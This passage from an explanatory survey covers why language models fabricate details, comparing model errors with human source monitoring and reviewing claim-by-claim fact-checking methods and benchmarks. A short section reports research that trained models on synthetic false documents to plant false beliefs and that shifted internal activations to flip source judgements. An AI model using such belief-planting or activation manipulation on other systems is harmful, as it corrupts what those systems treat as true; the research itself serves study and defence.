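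How often a model declines to answer also depends on the kind of name. On a larger set of names, Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. The type of fact requested also matters, as Lu and colleagues found with countries and fathers. Three other models of similar size, including the largest Bielik, never declined in 1,600 answers each, so whether the familiarity signal affects a model's answers seems to depend on how its developers trained it.

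### One signal, many claims

A model may recognise the person or thing in a question, but each claim in its answer can be true or false separately. Suppose it writes that Lewandowski is Polish, plays football and has won a world championship. The familiarity signal at the end of the question has a single value, which the model computes before writing any of these claims, so it can't be high for the two true claims and low for the false one. If the signal is strong enough to let the model answer, the model can add invented details to the true ones.

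Familiarity still helps to identify the names a model is likely to get wrong. In the companion study, Brzezinka sorted real names into ten groups by Wikipedia page views. In the largest Bielik model, the familiarity signal rose with popularity, and the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed group to 68% in the most-viewed. The signal also helped to predict errors after Brzezinka allowed for popularity.

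Fame affects what kind of errors a model makes as well as how many. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago, so the model's error may come from that association.

To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction by more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the name. These are their results for Llama-3-8B, by popularity of the subject:

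| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Error associated with the name | 1% | 14% |
| Other error | 94% | 34% |

The model made about half as many errors on the most popular subjects, but 29% of those errors drew on the name, compared with about 1% for the least popular.

Name-associated errors are also harder to remove through training. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions on which it had made other kinds of errors, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that type. But it declined only 28% of questions that led to name-associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on name-associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

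The researchers argue that the model produces these errors in much the same way as it recalls facts, so there is little internal difference for training or a detector to use. Some of this similarity comes from the sorting method, which selects the false answers that depend most on the name. But the researchers also found the similarity in parts of the computation that they had not used for sorting.

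### Signals about the answer itself

A model may also carry information about whether its answer will be right. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active on ordinary text about things not yet known, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

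The Bielik study offers tentative evidence that this improves with model size. Brzezinka trained *probes*, small classifiers that read one property from a model's internal activity, to separate famous athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. The AUROC reached 0.93 in the largest model, but only nine athletes were in the "wrong" group, and results for other model sizes and grading thresholds were inconsistent. Brzezinka calls the finding "suggestive". If it holds up, larger models may have the information they need to avoid false details about familiar people, even if they don't use it.

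Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why a model may fail to use such information. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. Just before the first word of each reply, they computed

Δ = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins a refusal

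A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering, and in 97.6% of cases the sign of Δ matched what the model then did. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, although Δ was usually lower for these than for answerable ones.

The components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying the later components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models attempted from about 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to about 42%. Even extreme amplification did not prevent every mistaken attempt.

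In Haiku, by contrast, refusal seems to be the default. Both accounts could be right, because they describe different models and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a familiar name changes the balance. They found similar circuits in models with 27 and 35 billion weights, but nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest commercial models.

The evidence for those models comes mainly from their answers. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. False recognition is therefore still fairly common, though a model that claims to recognise someone does not necessarily invent a biography. When the models in the study recognised a real public figure, they gave the person's gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. Those facts are easier to get right than a list of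 prizes or publications, and a first name alone often reveals gender.

Models can also get a question wrong even when they have learned the relevant fact, as Hu and colleagues found with pairs of scientists. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in a test but could not recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduced these failures to 11% or 12%. Haiku may likewise have learned some of Karpathy's real paper titles but failed to recall one when it needed one, though Lindsey and colleagues did not report testing this.

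## Do models fail in the way human source monitoring fails?

Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a real paper that other people wrote. In the voice experiment, students credited an assistant with words they had only imagined her saying. The claim that these are the same kind of failure rests on four premises:

1. Models and people make errors that look alike, because both join real elements that do not belong together.
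2. Neither keeps a label recording where a piece of information came from.
3. Both therefore infer its origin from other cues.
4. Both go wrong when the cues point to the wrong origin.

For the argument to hold, the mistake about origin must also produce the invented detail, since someone can forget where she read a fact and still get the fact right.

For a model, "source" can mean the training documents from which it learned a fact, or whatever supplied a piece of information in the current conversation (the user, a document or the model itself). These need separate tests because the model normally still has the conversation in its input when it answers, but not the training documents.

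### The same tests for people and models

The MuSR reference looks like a memory conjunction error. Such resemblances are easy to find by choosing examples, so giving models the tests that psychologists give people is more informative.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 lists of associated words that each left out one obvious word, as in the "sleep" experiment. The model correctly identified every word that had been on the lists, but it also wrongly identified 11.4% of the missing words as having been there, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected all the missing words. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger models were not susceptible to this error either.

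People accept the missing words far more often than models do, in some experiments up to 80% of the time, although Cao and colleagues count their result as a similarity between the two. Models probably accept fewer because the list stays in their input word for word, so they don't have to rely on its general meaning.

A test with pairs of names produced errors much more like the MuSR entry. Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and locations and paired them so that each name appeared in 1 to 20 pairs. They then asked GPT-4.1 whether it had seen certain pairs, half of which were new combinations of the same names.

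| Pairs per name | Studied pairs accepted | New combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

The model still recognised the real pairs, but it increasingly accepted false ones made from familiar parts. These errors began to rise only at three pairs per name, and the human experiments that Cao and colleagues use for comparison stop at four, so it is unclear how closely the two patterns match. The test also concerns which items belong together, so a model could fail it without judging where the items came from.

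### Telling its own words from the user's

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested that judgement directly in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a word-pair task from research on human reality monitoring. They gave it to six open models: four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion weights, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

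In half of the trials, a model received two related words, such as "bed" and "pillow", and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then rated how related the words were, judged whether it had been given the second word or had generated it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word with little delay, either in the same reply or a few turns later. They correctly identified 100% of their own words. For supplied words, accuracy ranged from 47.9% for the basic 12-billion-weight Gemma, when it judged over several turns, to 100% for Llama 3.3.

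The perfect score overstates how well the models could tell the sources apart, because they tended to label words as their own. In the condition where Gemma scored 47.9%, it labelled all of its own words correctly but also labelled more than half of the user's words as its own. Some errors began when a model wrote a different word from the one it was supposed to copy. But copying errors do not explain Gemma's low score, since it correctly identified the source of only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

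In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before judging any of them. In some conversations they also received feedback on each response. These are the average scores, with guessing at 50%:

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

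After the delay, the advantage reversed and supplied words were easier. Ranjan and colleagues interpret this as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived events leave richer detail than imagined ones. But a preference for answering "external" would have the same effect. A model that gave that answer 80% of the time, whatever the word, would be right about 80% of the supplied words and 20% of its own.

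A measure called *d*′ separates preference from ability:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of a model's own words that it labels as its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it labels as its own, and *z* converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. In the example, *H* and *F* are both 20%, so *d*′ is zero. Without feedback, *d*′ was close to zero for most models. They tended to answer "external" and hardly distinguished the two kinds of word. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a *d*′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations.

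Feedback nearly removed the gap between the two kinds of word without raising average accuracy. With feedback, Llama 3.3 improved slightly in the shorter conversations, to 2.28, but the basic 12-billion-weight Gemma fell to −0.95. This negative score means that Gemma tended to give the opposite of the right answer, so it must still have been distinguishing the words to some extent.

Feedback also made the models' confidence a worse guide to correctness. On average, models were 0.06 points more confident in their correct judgements than in their wrong ones without feedback, but 0.06 points less confident with it. In the shorter conversations with feedback, Llama 3.3's confidence distinguished its correct judgements from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

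A person's memory of a conversation fades over time, but a model's input normally still contains the earlier turns, with labels that show who wrote each one. The models therefore had labels and failed to use them, although some labels may have been missing. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum input length at the software's default, and any conversation that exceeded it would have lost its earliest turns.

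The experiments do not show why models invent facts, because the second word of a pair is neither true nor false. A model could misjudge the origin of every word without inventing anything, or judge every origin correctly and still credit Karpathy with the wrong paper. The results are more relevant to what happens after an error, since a model that takes its own earlier mistake for something the user said may build on it. The feedback results suggest that corrections will not reliably help. The study covers only two families of open models, so it gives no error rate for the strongest commercial ones.

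### What a source judgement depends on

Accuracy scores cannot show which cues a model uses. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) changed the possible cues in four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then said whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, a model answered "Paris" whether the document stated this or described melting snow, but it named the document as its source only when the document contained the answer.

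As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers could therefore alter the vectors for one part of a conversation without changing the words. They did this after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

The researchers first removed the document's vectors or replaced them with those of another document. No source judgement changed in any of the four models, so the models were not rereading the document to decide. The researchers then replaced the vectors for the question and answer with vectors from a run that used a different document. Every judgement then matched the run that supplied the new vectors. For example, a model that had read only about snow attributed "Paris" to its document.

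This is good evidence that models judge origin from traces of earlier processing, and that a misleading trace produces a wrong judgement. People similarly use cognitive operations as a clue that a memory came from imagination. The trace is also easy to manipulate. In the two smaller models, shifting the stored vectors along directions computed from other questions reversed at least 98.9% of judgements, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

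The trace may be closer to a label than anything the source-monitoring framework allows for, although Afendulev and colleagues caution that it need not be a single "source label". It may also indicate only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. A model that already has the answer "Paris" in its weights might then attribute that answer to a document it did not need.

The researchers also applied the same directions while the models were answering. This switched 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's from the document's false statement to the remembered fact, even though the models had been told to follow the document. The trace can therefore influence an answer while the model is producing it.

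These models judged their sources much better than the models in the word-pair task did. Afendulev and colleagues analysed only runs in which both the answer and the source judgement were as expected, but these made up at least 92% of runs in nearly every condition. The conversations were short and concerned one fact, and the question about its source came immediately. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the internal activity of three models differed between names taken from a passage and names recalled from the weights. This difference became clearer from the middle layers onwards.

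In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude, as though Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity before the reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended. Like the students who imagined a word in the speaker's voice, Claude attributed the word to the wrong source when its internal state was misleading.

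### Source amnesia and training documents

Facts learned in training are a harder case. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) propose that some model errors are a form of *source amnesia*. People with source amnesia remember information but not where they learned it. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source for its description. The model cited and summarised a paper that does not exist.

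The example shows that the model could not name a source, but not that this caused the error. Descriptions of detritivores appear in many documents, so there may be no single source to name. A model can also invent a reference without having confused two sources. Berberette and colleagues also imagine a model that mixes medical literature with fiction because it cannot tell them apart. That source error would produce a blended fabrication, but they give no observed case.

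Ordinary training does little to make a model link facts to the documents they came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to change this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 documents about fictional people, each with an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

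When the model answered correctly, it ranked the right identifier first 47.3% of the time. It could identify sources this way only if the identifier followed every sentence in the training documents, or if the model learned to recite the rest of a document before giving its identifier. An identifier that appeared once, at the beginning or end, became linked to the document as a whole, and the model could not retrieve it from a single fact. The training data also had to include shuffled copies of each document.

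Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more realistic documents in *Cite Pretrain*, including Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, and identified them by title. They compared only adding the title to each document with a method that also generates questions and answers linking facts to titles. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights named the right document in a collection of new fictional texts.

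| Training | Shown the whole document | Given a question and its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title added | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Title added, more repetitions | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Questions linking facts and titles | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Extra repetition taught the model to link titles to documents, but not to individual facts. The third method worked better partly because it trained the model to go from facts to titles. The model also relied on resemblance. In another analysis of these texts, 55.9% of its citations were right when the correct title closely resembled the question and answer, and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles resembled them more. The model therefore seems to infer a source partly from its topic, as people do from meaning, and partly from a learned link between the fact and the title.

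If source amnesia caused models to invent facts, training them to name sources should make their answers more accurate, but the results are mixed. Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of correct answers from 80.9% to 88.8% by putting an identifier after every sentence. Using random numbers as identifiers raised it further, to 95.9%, even though the model was then worse at naming sources (39.8%). On questions about scientific papers, Huang and colleagues raised the share of correct citations from 2.4% to 32.6%, while the answer score rose only from 65.7 to 66.6. Answers improved more on other tasks, but the training method also restated the facts many times, which could have helped without any memory for sources.

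GPT-4.1 also answered well without citing correctly. It scored 93.0 for its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could not restrict the model to their list of titles and had not trained it on them. Still, a model can often be right about a fact without being able to name a document that supports it.

Even an explicit warning in the training text may not stay attached to the information. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on false documents that each opened with a statement that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warnings weakened the effect of the training, but the models could still come to treat the content as true, even though they easily recognised the warning when shown the documents and asked whether to trust them. People likewise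 came to believe a false statement about the Atlantic that they had read in a story they knew was fiction. The model result is the best evidence that losing track of a source can lead a model to state something false, though the model took the false statement from the documents and did not invent it.

### What a model could confuse

One objection to the comparison with human source monitoring is that people can confuse perceived events with imagined ones, and this distinction has no counterpart in a model, which has perceived nothing. Its training text all arrives in the same form, whether it is a news report or a novel, without the sights and sounds that help a person recognise a real event.

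A defender can reply that the framework concerns inference from cues of any kind, whether or not anyone experiences them. The definition of source monitoring does not require a sound or a picture. This reply works for conversations, where the user's words and the model's words have different origins and changing an internal trace changes the judgement about the source.

The comparison with human source monitoring works less well for a reference that a model writes from its weights. A person who misattributes a memory has judged its origin, even if quickly. When a model writes "EMNLP" after the title of the MuSR paper, it has to produce a likely venue, but no experiment has shown that it also judges where that venue came from. If it doesn't, misleading cues about the source can't explain a wrong venue.

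Another objection is that a model produces true and false statements by the same process, next-token prediction. This matters less than it seems, because the source-monitoring framework also attributes correct and mistaken judgements to a single process. The objection also oversimplifies how models work. Cheang and colleagues compared the internal states from which Llama-3-8B produced its answers. In a late layer, the average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among states that produced correct answers, and about the same among states that produced errors associated with the name in the question. It was about 0.5 among states that produced other errors, which suggests that the name influenced those errors less and the wording of the question influenced them more.

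These two groups of errors may need to be compared with different kinds of human error. An error such as saying Obama was born in Chicago uses a real association in the wrong role, much as a memory conjunction error combines real parts. The other errors look more like guesses.

### Gist and gap filling

Fuzzy-trace theory offers an explanation that does not require judging sources. A model may have learned the gist of a fact but not its exact form. GPT-4o's date for Kalai's dissertation was only a year off, and many of the unverified references in Naser's audit resembled real titles. The theory also explains why the missing-word test has so little effect on models, since the exact list is still in the input. It explains less when the model has learned nothing about the subject. Tedoso Hall does not exist, so a model that places it in the United States cannot be relying on a remembered gist.

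Psychologists call general knowledge of what a kind of thing is usually like a *schema*. A person who remembers visiting an office may also report a desk that was not there, because offices usually have desks. Similarly, a model that has learned how athletes' biographies usually go can supply a club and a medal for an athlete who never existed. This gap-filling account applies both to made-up subjects and to subjects the model only partly knows, and it fits what is known about how models produce text.

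Models also seem to fill gaps when describing their own internal states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's work on injected concepts, using large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts.

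The 2024 paper *Confabulation* reports that false answers read more like stories than true ones do. A classifier scored texts from 0 to 1 for how much they resembled a narrative. In one collection of responses written by people, hallucinated responses averaged 0.620, partly hallucinated ones 0.606 and true ones 0.518. But in a collection where ChatGPT generated the false answers, those answers averaged 0.655, only slightly above the 0.638 for the correct reference answers. This is little support for the idea that a tendency to tell coherent stories leads models to invent details.

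Gap filling therefore fits most blended fabrications better than source monitoring does. Source monitoring fits a narrower set of errors, those about who said what in a conversation. Gist memory probably accounts for some details that are close to the truth.

### Results that would separate the explanations

Researchers in Slovenia have begun to compare people and models more directly. *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, reports an early step in a University of Ljubljana study, part of a larger project on AI confabulation and human cognition. Three cognitive science students labeled 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts designed to provoke errors, and found unsupported or misleading claims presented as fact in 59% of them. The categories include knowledge gaps, false assumptions in the question and attempts to induce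 a false memory. Because the prompts were designed to provoke errors, the 59% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. This part of the project also did not test people on the same prompts.

*Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025), a plan published by the University of Vienna, proposes parallel tasks for people and language models. The tasks would replace short word lists with ambiguous or misleading questions that require people to draw on long-term memory and check what they recall. Models would receive matching prompts. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when the prompts are vague, but the plan contains no results. Even if people and models had similar error rates, they could be making the same mistakes for different reasons.

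Rewording a question can help narrow down why a model got it wrong. If the model filled a gap because it never learned the fact, no rewording should produce the right answer except by luck. If it learned the fact but chose the wrong one, some wording may recover it. Kim and colleagues tried 30 rewordings per question, along with different instructions and sampling settings, and found that about ten rewordings were enough for a fairly stable classification. A single retry is not enough, because even when some rewording could correct the answer, a Gemma model typically answered correctly on only 17% of rewordings and a Llama model on 13%. A recovered answer still does not prove a source error, because the model may have failed to retrieve the fact the first time.

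A sharper test would use artificial training documents, so that the researchers know where every fact occurs. Suppose that each document describes a fictional scientist, and that some mention a prize. The explanations predict different wrong answers when someone asks which prize a scientist won:

| Explanation | Expected wrong answer | What should change the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source confusion | A prize from another scientist's document | Making the two documents more or less alike in style, with the same facts |
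| Gist memory | A prize similar in meaning to the right one | How well the model learned the exact name of the prize |
| Gap filling | The most common prize in the field, even for a scientist in no document | How common each prize is in the training data |

Changing the style while keeping the facts the same would correspond to changing the imagined voice in the experiment with students. Researchers could also train one copy of the model to name its source documents and train another on the same facts, repeated as often, without document names. If the first copy then made fewer errors such as crediting one scientist with another's prize, source confusion would be a cause of blended fabrications. If both copies kept giving the most common prize, better memory for sources would not fix the problem.

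## Checking the claims against outside sources

A person or program with access to reliable sources can check an answer that mixes true and invented details, whatever caused the mixture. This is difficult because the true details will pass the check.

### From one verdict to many

A checker that gives one verdict on a whole answer must either reject a mostly true biography as if it were entirely false or accept it with its errors, so the reader doesn't learn which claims to distrust.

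Judging each sentence separately doesn't solve the problem. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore checked atomic claims, and most later systems follow the same basic procedure. Take the false answer about Haruki Murakami, "He won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels exploring alienation and surrealism":

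1. Split the answer into atomic claims, here "He won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" and "He wrote novels exploring alienation and surrealism".
2. Make each claim self-contained by replacing "He" with "Haruki Murakami".
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim, from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from the web.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence. A list of laureates gives Jon Fosse for 2023, so the first claim fails, while the second passes.
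5. Combine the verdicts. One claim out of two has support, so the answer scores 50%.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to make a sentence self-contained, then identify the relationships in it, and then split it. The model can also stop early and report that the sentence contains nothing to verify.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the final score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Because of the second assumption, the score is less useful for a blend than the separate verdicts it averages. The Murakami answer scores 50% even though the claim that answers the question is false. Adding eight true facts about Murakami would raise the score to 90% without correcting the error.

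### How well the checkers work

Min and colleagues first paid people about $4 per biography to check the claims. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. The researchers then automated the procedure and estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. The individual verdicts may be less accurate than that, because a checker that accepts ten false claims and rejects ten true ones still gets the overall score exactly right.

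SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. It is thorough, but *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single claim can require 13 calls to models and search engines, and that SAFE often searches for the same evidence again because it checks each claim separately.

Their own system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and keeps reusable notes. They trained it on 1,447 worked examples of checking written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct labels. The table shows results on answers that people had labelled claim by claim. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims.

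| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 47.4% | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| SAFE (2024) | 65.6% | 62.1 | 106.9 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 36.3% | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| EAVer (2026), 8 billion weights | 35.9% | 74.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 72.2 | 0 |

The number of searches is an average over this set and a second one. Even the best checker here accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The figures cover only claims that a system extracted in roughly the same words as the human annotators, so they leave out errors the system never extracted as claims. On this set, Claude came close to EAVer without looking anything up, but on the second set it accepted 69% of unsupported claims, compared with EAVer's 42%.

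Splitting a sentence can distort a claim or remove context that the judge needs, so *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and maps the links between the people and things it mentions. If the map is simple, the system judges the sentence directly. If not, it judges the links one at a time, rewrites any unresolved part as a new claim and searches again.

The ElementCheck evaluation uses balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%. ElementCheck averaged 64.8% with the small model GPT-4o-mini and 70.4% with the larger Qwen3-235B. SAFE, tested only with GPT-4o-mini, averaged 53.5%. ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore, which like SAFE dates from 2024, is less clear. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered with GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore scored 74.4% and ElementCheck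 73.8%, though ElementCheck was better at separating refuted sentences from those with too little evidence. Nobody has yet compared ElementCheck and EAVer under the same conditions.

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the system caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences when it searched once and read ten search snippets. It caught 11% with twenty snippets and 9% with passages from full web pages. They suggest that extra text adds noise. In a blend, some of that text may also confirm the anchors, which could make the whole sentence look supported. Searching again for the doubtful part raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95% to 89%.

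### One false claim among many true ones

Even if a checker is equally good at judging every claim, its warnings become less reliable as the share of true claims rises. Suppose it catches 70% of false claims, slightly better than EAVer did, and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. For answers with 20 claims, these are the average results:

| False claims in the answer | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
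|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 27% |

If π is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims caught and *w* the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*w*)

The checker catches 70% of false claims in every row. But when only one of the 20 claims is false, the 19 true claims can set off false alarms, and nearly three in four flags are mistaken.

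Combining the flags on individual claims into one verdict on the whole answer makes things worse. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and misses 30% of false ones, and its errors are independent, an entirely true answer with 20 claims gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one of the 20 claims is false, the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 96%. Rejecting every answer with a flag would therefore hardly distinguish the two.

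All of this is dilution. The false claim in a blend may also be harder to judge, which would lower the 70% itself, and there is some evidence of this for details close to the truth. EAVer rates its confidence in each claim before checking it. Its verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 80.4% of low-confidence claims and 67.3% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues explain the dip using the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages that mention both years. Claims with obscure names or technical terms lead to narrower searches and better evidence.

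*Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a study of half-truths, seems to support the same idea, but its results table probably contains a mistake. The researchers trained a classifier to label political claims as true, false or half-true, using short justifications taken from professional fact-checks. They report that it found 71% of the half-truths, 87% of the false claims and 92% of the true ones. But the rows of the table add up to the number of test claims of each kind, which implies that the researchers swapped two of their measures. Recalculating from the table gives 85% for half-truths and 79% to 80% for the others, so half-truths were not the hardest to find. The 71% is the share of the classifier's "half-true" labels that were right. The half-truths were also mostly claims that misled by leaving something out, so they differ from blends.

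None of these studies tested the same false claim in both a mostly true answer and a mostly false one, which would directly measure how much harder the claim is to detect among true ones.

### True claims joined falsely

Splitting a text into claims can also hide an error completely. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it search results to work from. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a man who never existed. The invented detail is that the two men are the same person, which the biography never states as a separate claim.

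To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five passages retrieved for a name and asked for a biography. They also developed a corrected score, D-FActScore. It first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the one Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. People scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

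| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama looks more accurate than Tulu under the original score but less accurate under the corrected one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim true, but worse at telling apart people who share a name. The rates are high partly because the test used only ambiguous names, and the models are old. But the flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the model. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order, but its scores were too high, with Llama at 86.4%.

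A text can also report true events in a false order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she then goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts from books and television scripts, each with a correct summary. A language model split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled these events, and the model wrote a fluent new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order, from 80–90% in the easy version to 5–15% in the extreme one. A detector has to score the correct summaries above the shuffled ones. The table gives the AUROC for three methods, all using GPT-4o-mini.

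| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One verdict on the whole summary | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, because the claims it checks are the same in both versions. Here, judging the whole text at once works better than splitting it into claims, because the judge at least reads the events in order.

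DoveScore is the repair that Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims and also checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = α × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − α) × *S*_d

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, *S*ₑ and *S*_d are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and *S*ₒ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A summary with five events and five descriptions, all true, but with one of the ten event pairs reversed, scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If the checker mistakenly rejects one true description in the version with the events in the right order, that version scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, lower than the misordered one. Ordinary checking errors can outweigh a small change in order, which may be why DoveScore does little better than guessing at the extreme level. On average it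 does only 0.01 better than the single verdict.

Causal claims raise the same problem. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and D-FActScore would not catch the false "because". The system in *TRUST Agents* (2026) prompts a model to return the atomic claims, a logical formula connecting them, and any causal links, so that the links can be checked too. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes another fix, which compares the retrieved evidence with the full claim after splitting, so that the judge has the context that splitting removed.

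Each repair restores one kind of connection, and a designer has to anticipate which kinds matter. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth, though they note that one may exist outside the works they collected. They add that even a split that preserved truth might not preserve what a reader would infer from the original.

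### Checking references field by field

A reference is already divided into fields, so a checker doesn't have to decide how to split it, but does have to check the fields together. A working link, or an identifier that leads to a real paper, proves only that some paper exists. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested got the DOI right in more than half of its references, but got all the fields right in only about a tenth.

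*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are valid and the rest contain one of 14 types of error. A program that only tested whether the DOI worked caught just 21.8% of the false references.

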